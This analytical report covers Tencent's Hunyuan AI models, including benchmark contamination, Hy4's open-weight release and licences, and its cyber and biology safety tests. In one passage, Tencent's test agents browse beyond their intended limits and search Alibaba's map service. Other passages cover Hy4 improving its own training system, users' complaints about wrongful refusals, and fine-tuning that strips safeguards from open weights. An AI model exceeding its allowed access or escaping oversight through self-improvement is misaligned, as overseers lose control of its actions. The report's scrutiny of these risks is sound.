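Yao applied this view of testing at Tencent. According to 零态LT, he found that the previous team had mixed test questions into the training data, which raised Hunyuan's scores without making it more useful. He asked Lau to have top management ignore leaderboards for at least a year after the new model came out, and Lau agreed. 零态LT names no source for this account, so the details are uncertain, but the request fits what Yao has said in public.

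In the June conversation he criticised Chinese developers for gaming leaderboards, saying that developers can fit a model too closely to benchmarks. Benchmark questions tend to be long, precise and asked once, while real users write a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions.

Tencent still quotes rankings. It said in its third-quarter results, published on 18 November, that Hy4 was the top Chinese model on the Agent Arena leaderboard at its launch. Hy4 launched less than seven months after Hy3 preview, the first model under Yao. If the reported agreement is real, it probably covers how management judges the Hunyuan team and still lets the company advertise good results.

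On 21 November, Yao and his team answered questions on Reddit for two hours. Users objected that Tencent had not published Hy4's results on common benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or SWE-bench, which Yao helped to create. Without these results, outsiders cannot easily compare Hy4 with other models. The team replied that the benchmarks are old and that scores on them have reached their ceiling, Yicai reports. It publishes results on newer, harder benchmarks instead, such as Agents' Last Exam.

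The reply is only partly convincing. A test on which every leading model scores near the maximum cannot distinguish them, but it can still show how a small or cheap model compares with older ones, and publishing the score takes little effort. The team also relies on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. 字母榜's *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (2026) describes one in which 85 Tencent employees rated the results of 259 office tasks. The smaller Hy4 flash averaged 2.79 out of 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 2.81. This kind of test measures office work better than a science exam does, but readers have to trust Tencent's choice of tasks.

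### A long game and a larger model

In the June conversation, Yao also answered the charge that Tencent had started too late. He called AI a "long-term game" and compared its current state to that of personal computers in the 1970s. He expected the field to become more varied, and said a world in which chatbots were the only super-apps would be "very bleak". Deng (2026) reports in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* that Yao saw unfilled trillion-dollar markets, including robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

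Tencent is behind, so it has an interest in calling the race long, but Yao gave reasons for saying so and admitted that Tencent's earlier models and products had taken detours. He wants to build a lasting organisation in China that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI) and balances solid basic training, useful products and exploratory research. He thinks China does too little exploratory research.

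Reddit users asked why Hy4 has only 770 billion parameters when ByteDance and Moonshot seemed to be moving towards three or even five trillion. The team answered that a well-made smaller model can beat a larger one and costs less, according to 每日经济新闻's *“像赌一把全押”* (2026). The team also said that the next Hunyuan model would be much larger. These answers are compatible, because a team that uses a given size well can still gain from a bigger model.

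The plan for a larger model is harder to reconcile with the shortage of chips. When asked whether Hunyuan could catch up under the restrictions, the team said only that it was getting as much as it could from its resources. Three days earlier, Lau had warned of a delay. A much larger model needs more computation to train, so with fewer advanced chips Tencent will have to wait longer, train more efficiently or settle for a smaller increase in size.

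Another user posted a scale of progress towards AGI on which level 2 matches the median skilled adult and level 3 the top tenth. 第一财经's *姚顺雨团队回应近百个问题* (2026) reports that the team put Hy4 at 2.5. This was a quick answer in an online chat, not based on a test, but it suggests that the team thinks it can already measure its models against general human-level ability.

### Safety, openness and severe risk

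The most specific answers on safety also came from the Reddit session. One user feared that Hy4's safeguards would block security engineers who investigate break-ins or analyse malicious software. According to 字母榜, the team said Hy4 is good at finding software vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them, and that the team still has to reduce wrongful refusals. 钛媒体's *姚顺雨现身Reddit答问两小时* reports that the team had filtered material on exploits and attacks out of the training data. 钛媒体 labels that article as AI-generated, so this needs confirmation.

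The team also described an experiment in which Hy4, running in a research framework called Hyra 2.0, improved the training system for a small model and then trained one that scored better on several tests. Most of the gain came from faster processing, and the team said Hy4 was still poor at judging which training ideas were worth trying. AI systems that improve their own successors are a central concern in debates about severe AI risk, because progress could outrun human oversight. Hunyuan's results are modest, but Tencent is pursuing this capability, and the team is now developing Hyra 3.0.

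Tencent has made a limited promise about openness. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said it was committed to "responsible open-source AI development" and would publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days". It released the weights and a safety report on 20 November. The next day, someone asked whether Tencent would still publish its weights if it had the most powerful AI in the world. The team confirmed only that it would continue open releases at the present stage.

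Yao did not discuss catastrophic risk, a slowdown in AI development or safety regulation in either *The Second Half* or the June conversation, and Tong did not raise these subjects in the conversation either. Yao came closest when he recalled that his doctoral thesis had listed "safe and robust deployment" among its goals for future work, and when he rejected the fear, which he associated with Silicon Valley, that AI will take everyone's job within a year or two. Their silence is weak evidence about what they believe, since the conversation took place at a sales conference for cloud customers.

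The remarks by Ma that 电厂 excerpts from 2024 to 2026 are about competition and products. His 2018 principle that AI should be controllable relates to safety, but it does not show how likely he thinks a disaster is or whether he would accept a slowdown. The regulation Lau discussed in November was the American restriction on computing power, which he treated as an obstacle to training Tencent's next model. His comments therefore do not show what he thinks of rules meant to make AI safer.

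## What Tencent has released: open weights, licences and safety tests

Tencent has published the weights of all its Hy3 and Hy4 language models. It was more selective before 2026. In December 2025, for example, it offered Hunyuan 2.0 to developers through its cloud API and said it would open related models later (Dataconomy, 2025). When Tencent released Hy4's weights in November 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported that all the Hy language models were open, but its list starts with Hy3 preview and omits Hunyuan 2.0.

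| Model | Weights released | Parameters (billions) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 52 active | Tencent's own |
| Hunyuan small models | July 2025 | 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 | Hunyuan community licence (7B) |
| Hy3 preview | 23 April 2026 | 295 total, 21 active | Unclear |
| Hy3 | Early July 2026 | 295 total, 21 active | Apache 2.0 |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August 2026 | 770 total, 49 active | Apache 2.0 |
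| Hy4 flash | By 19 November 2026 | Smaller than Hy4 | Unclear |
| Hy4 | 20 November 2026 | 770 total, 49 active | Apache 2.0 |

The small models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Tencent trained them much like Hunyuan-A13B, one of its mixture-of-experts models. Their licence entry comes from the European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page, which covers the 7B model. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 24)* (2026) described Hy3 preview as open-source, but it is unclear which licence came with it.

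Hy4 is too large for an ordinary computer. *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026) gives the file sizes as 598 gigabytes for Hy3 and 1.56 terabytes for Hy4 preview, or about two bytes per parameter. Tencent also publishes a compressed version that needs about half the space, with instructions for running it on eight processors. Companies, universities and criminal groups can all rent a server of that kind.

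Tencent has also released open image, video and 3D models, mostly on stricter terms. Tencent (2025) released HunyuanImage 2.1 under the Hunyuan community licence, and did the same with HunyuanImage 3.0 and Hunyuan3D 2.0. The video model HunyuanCustom came with the 2024 version of that licence.

### The Hunyuan community licence

Anyone can download a model under the community licence, but it permits much less than an ordinary open-source licence. The terms below are from the version Tencent (2025) issued with HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025. The wording also covers language models, but Tencent writes a new text for each release, so some terms for Hunyuan-7B may differ.

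The licence grants rights everywhere except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent (2025) had excluded the same three territories that January, in the licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0. The exclusion also applies to a model's output, so a studio in Brazil that makes a poster with HunyuanImage 3.0 may not display it in Berlin. Tencent does not explain the exclusion in the licence, but it probably wanted to avoid local laws on AI and data protection.

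Under clause 4, a company whose products had more than 100 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release has no rights until Tencent grants it a separate licence, which Tencent may refuse. This shuts out rivals such as Alibaba and ByteDance. A start-up that passes 100 million users after the release keeps its rights to that model.

Clause 5 forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other AI model", except Hunyuan itself and "Model Derivatives". Clause 1 defines these derivatives to include any model trained on Hunyuan's output to perform similarly. So a developer can apparently copy Hunyuan's abilities into a new model (a technique called distillation) if the new model stays under Tencent's terms. It is hard to tell whether the ban or the exception applies when someone trains an existing model on Hunyuan's output.

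Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and bind the next user to the same restrictions. Anyone who builds a service on it must tell customers who provides the service and that Tencent has no connection with it. If a user breaks the terms, Tencent may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to the Hong Kong courts.

An attached policy bars twenty uses, including military purposes, malware, fake reviews and false information meant to influence elections. Users may not let the model make high-stakes automated decisions in fields such as policing, medicine, credit, hiring and insurance, and they may not circumvent Tencent's safeguards. The policy does not name biological or chemical weapons, though its general bans on harm and terrorism would cover them.

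### The move to Apache 2.0

Tencent had moved to Apache 2.0 by July 2026, when it released Hy3. It said the licence reflected its "commitment to model openness and a multi-model ecosystem", which hardly explains why it changed the licence. The same announcement points to a commercial reason. Tencent was launching Hy3 globally and named Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce company, as a partner. Under the old licence, Cafe24's customers in South Korea would have needed a separate agreement to run the model.

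Apache 2.0 excludes no countries, sets no limit on users and has no list of barred uses. The main requirements for redistributing the model are to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark any changed files. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) confirms that Hy4 has the same licence.

The ban on circumventing safeguards ended with the old terms. It had given Tencent a legal basis for acting against a company that openly sold a version without them, though it would not have stopped a criminal.

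Suppose a German firm wants to fine-tune a Tencent model (train it further on the firm's own data) to process insurance claims. It also wants to sell the result and use the model's output to train an unrelated model.

| Step | Community licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model in Germany | No, because the licence grants no rights in the EU | Yes |
| Sell the result to German customers | No, for the same reason | Yes, with the licence, notices and marked changes |
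| Train an unrelated model on the output | No, and clause 5 would forbid it outside the EU too | Yes |

A subsidiary in Singapore could fine-tune the older model and sell it in most of Asia, but it could not send the model or its output to customers in Germany. If the product decided claims automatically, it would probably also fall under the barred uses. With Hy4, the firm needs no permission from Tencent, though EU law still applies to what it sells.

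### Tencent's safety tests of Hy4

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and released its weights and system card sixteen days later. Until then, outsiders could use the model only through Tencent's products and online services such as OpenRouter, whose operators can watch for abuse and block users. Tencent could have published the card during that time but released it with the weights, so outside researchers could not examine it early enough for any criticism to affect the release.

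The card covers Tencent's evaluation methods, test results and known risks. 凤凰网科技 reports that Tencent said it was continuing its practice of publishing safety assessments with its models. However, Tencent's information page for the previous release, Hy4 preview, lists the model's known faults but reports no cybersecurity or biology tests. Hy4 preview has as many parameters as Hy4, and its weights had been public for twelve weeks when the card appeared.

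Tencent announced its main safety findings at the launch. It had filtered material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). This confirms what the Hunyuan team reportedly said on Reddit. 智东西 adds that Tencent kept defensive material on repairing vulnerabilities and writing proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Tencent's security staff then tested Hy4 and found no sign that it made hacking more likely, according to a fuller Reuters report. Moonshot had limited the offensive abilities of its newest model a month before Tencent's launch.

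Filtering is harder to get around than training a model to refuse, because a user can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal but can't so easily get it to use skills it never learned. But attack and defence overlap. A proof of concept usually has to trigger the flaw, and an attacker can build on it. Filtering also makes a model less useful to defenders, who need reverse engineering and penetration testing too.

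For biology, Tencent had its own experts review records of Hy4's work. 智东西 reports that they found Hy4 had a strong grasp of basic biology but a limited ability to turn this into experiments someone could carry out. Hy4 was clearly behind frontier models at designing open-ended experiments, and the reviewers did not find that it significantly lowered the barrier to causing biological or chemical harm.

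These accounts give no scores, task counts or test names, so they don't show how strong the evidence for Tencent's conclusions was. The biology finding also depends on Hy4's weakness at planning experiments. Tencent is working to make its models better at scientific research, so it will have to repeat the review for each new model.

The fuller Reuters report also describes an incident in October. AI agents that Tencent was using to test other companies' models behaved unexpectedly while browsing the web and searched for information on Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said that its Hunyuan models were not involved and that an internal review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control of its agents' internet access and closer monitoring. The harm seems slight, but Tencent failed to keep its test agents within their intended limits.

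Tencent has published figures on how often Hy4 reports its own failures in mathematics. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4给出悬置65年几何难题否定答案* (2026) describes a test on 140 open problems. Of the answers Hy4 presented as solutions, 9.5% were wrong, compared with 14.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Hy4 failed to solve a problem, it flagged its proof as incomplete in 95.7% of cases. Hy4 also settled Hammer's problem, a 65-year-old question in geometric tomography, by constructing two different convex bodies with identical X-ray data from two point sources. It succeeded in one of eight attempts and reported failure in the other seven.

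On 4 December, Tencent published Hy4's full reasoning on the 52 problems it had solved, and HyProver, a system in which several agents work on a proof. Mathematicians can now check how Hy4 reached those results. The figures are good evidence that Hy4 is fairly honest about its proofs, but little evidence of how it responds when someone asks for help with an attack.

No independent safety test of Hy4 appears to have been public by early December 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by another developer in November, compares the model Beam with twelve open models on tests that include dangerous biological knowledge. The comparison includes models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba but none from Tencent. The full Hy4 may have come out too late to be included, but Hy3 and Hy4 preview had been available for months.

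### Hy4's part in its own development

Hy4 preview was the first Hunyuan model that Tencent used to improve the model's own development. According to Tencent, the model worked on training methods, data strategies, evaluation systems and the low-level code that runs on the processors. It proposed changes, ran experiments and used the results in the next round. Tencent calls this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop".

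Tencent has published two figures for the gains in throughput, the amount of data a system processes in a given time:

- Hy4 preview found bottlenecks in the system that runs the finished model and raised its throughput by 31.8%. The same work then takes about 24% less time.
- Hy4's experiment with Hyra 2.0, which the team discussed on Reddit, raised the throughput of the training system by 20.1%, according to 智东西. A training run of the same size then takes about 17% less time.

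The second figure matters more for self-improvement, because faster training lets the team try more ideas or train a larger model with the chips it has. But Tencent measured the gain on a small internal model with the same architecture as Hy4, and it could be smaller on a model with 770 billion parameters. Faster training also doesn't make up for Hy4's weakness at choosing ideas.

Hy4 and Hyra 2.0 have also produced two scientific models, which Tencent has released openly. HyCell analyses data from single cells. On seven cell atlases that were not in its training data, it performed about as well overall as Stack, the leading model of its kind, with a fourteenth of the parameters. HyPDE predicts physical processes. 智东西 reports that it made smaller errors than the leading model, Walrus, on 8 to 10 of 13 datasets, depending on how far ahead it had to predict. So with the right framework, Hy4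 can already do useful research on small, specialised models, where experiments need few resources and the results are easy to score.

### The argument over open weights

The main objection to releasing weights is that the developer cannot take them back. If someone finds a dangerous use for a model offered only through an API, the company can block the user or change the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, Tencent can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

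Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks and possible defences, reports that fine-tuning has already stripped safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about agents that could cause a pandemic. Researchers have found a way to alter the weights that makes fine-tuning less effective at recovering hazardous abilities, but they demonstrated it on genomic models, which work with genetic sequences.

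Tencent made safeguards easier to remove by releasing Hy4's base model, from before post-training, along with the finished model. The base model may have few refusals to remove. In that version, the main safeguard is the data filter, and someone with enough material on hacking could teach the model some of what Tencent left out. Tencent also supplies resources for fine-tuning, which honest developers need but which are just as useful to someone with bad intentions.

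There is a good case for openness too. The German firm can adapt Hy4 to its needs and run it on its own machines, so its customers' data never has to leave the company. Researchers don't need Tencent's permission to study the model or test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. A security team can keep using it even if Tencent raises its prices or withdraws the service.

The release of Hy4 probably has a small marginal risk, meaning that it adds little danger beyond what attackers could do without it. The model's performance is close to that of other open Chinese models and well below that of the best closed ones, so an attacker who couldn't get Hy4 would have good substitutes.

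Withholding weights can also slow defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this trade-off for cybersecurity. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. If defenders can use the closed models, they have a few months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a comparable model. But nobody has measured how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection, so it is uncertain whether a few months are enough.

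The argument that an attacker could get the same help from other open models also gets weaker as Tencent catches up. It would no longer hold if Tencent's next, much larger model were clearly better than all of them. Tencent would then need stronger evidence than it has published for Hy4, including tests by outsiders before the release and attempts to train the safeguards away.
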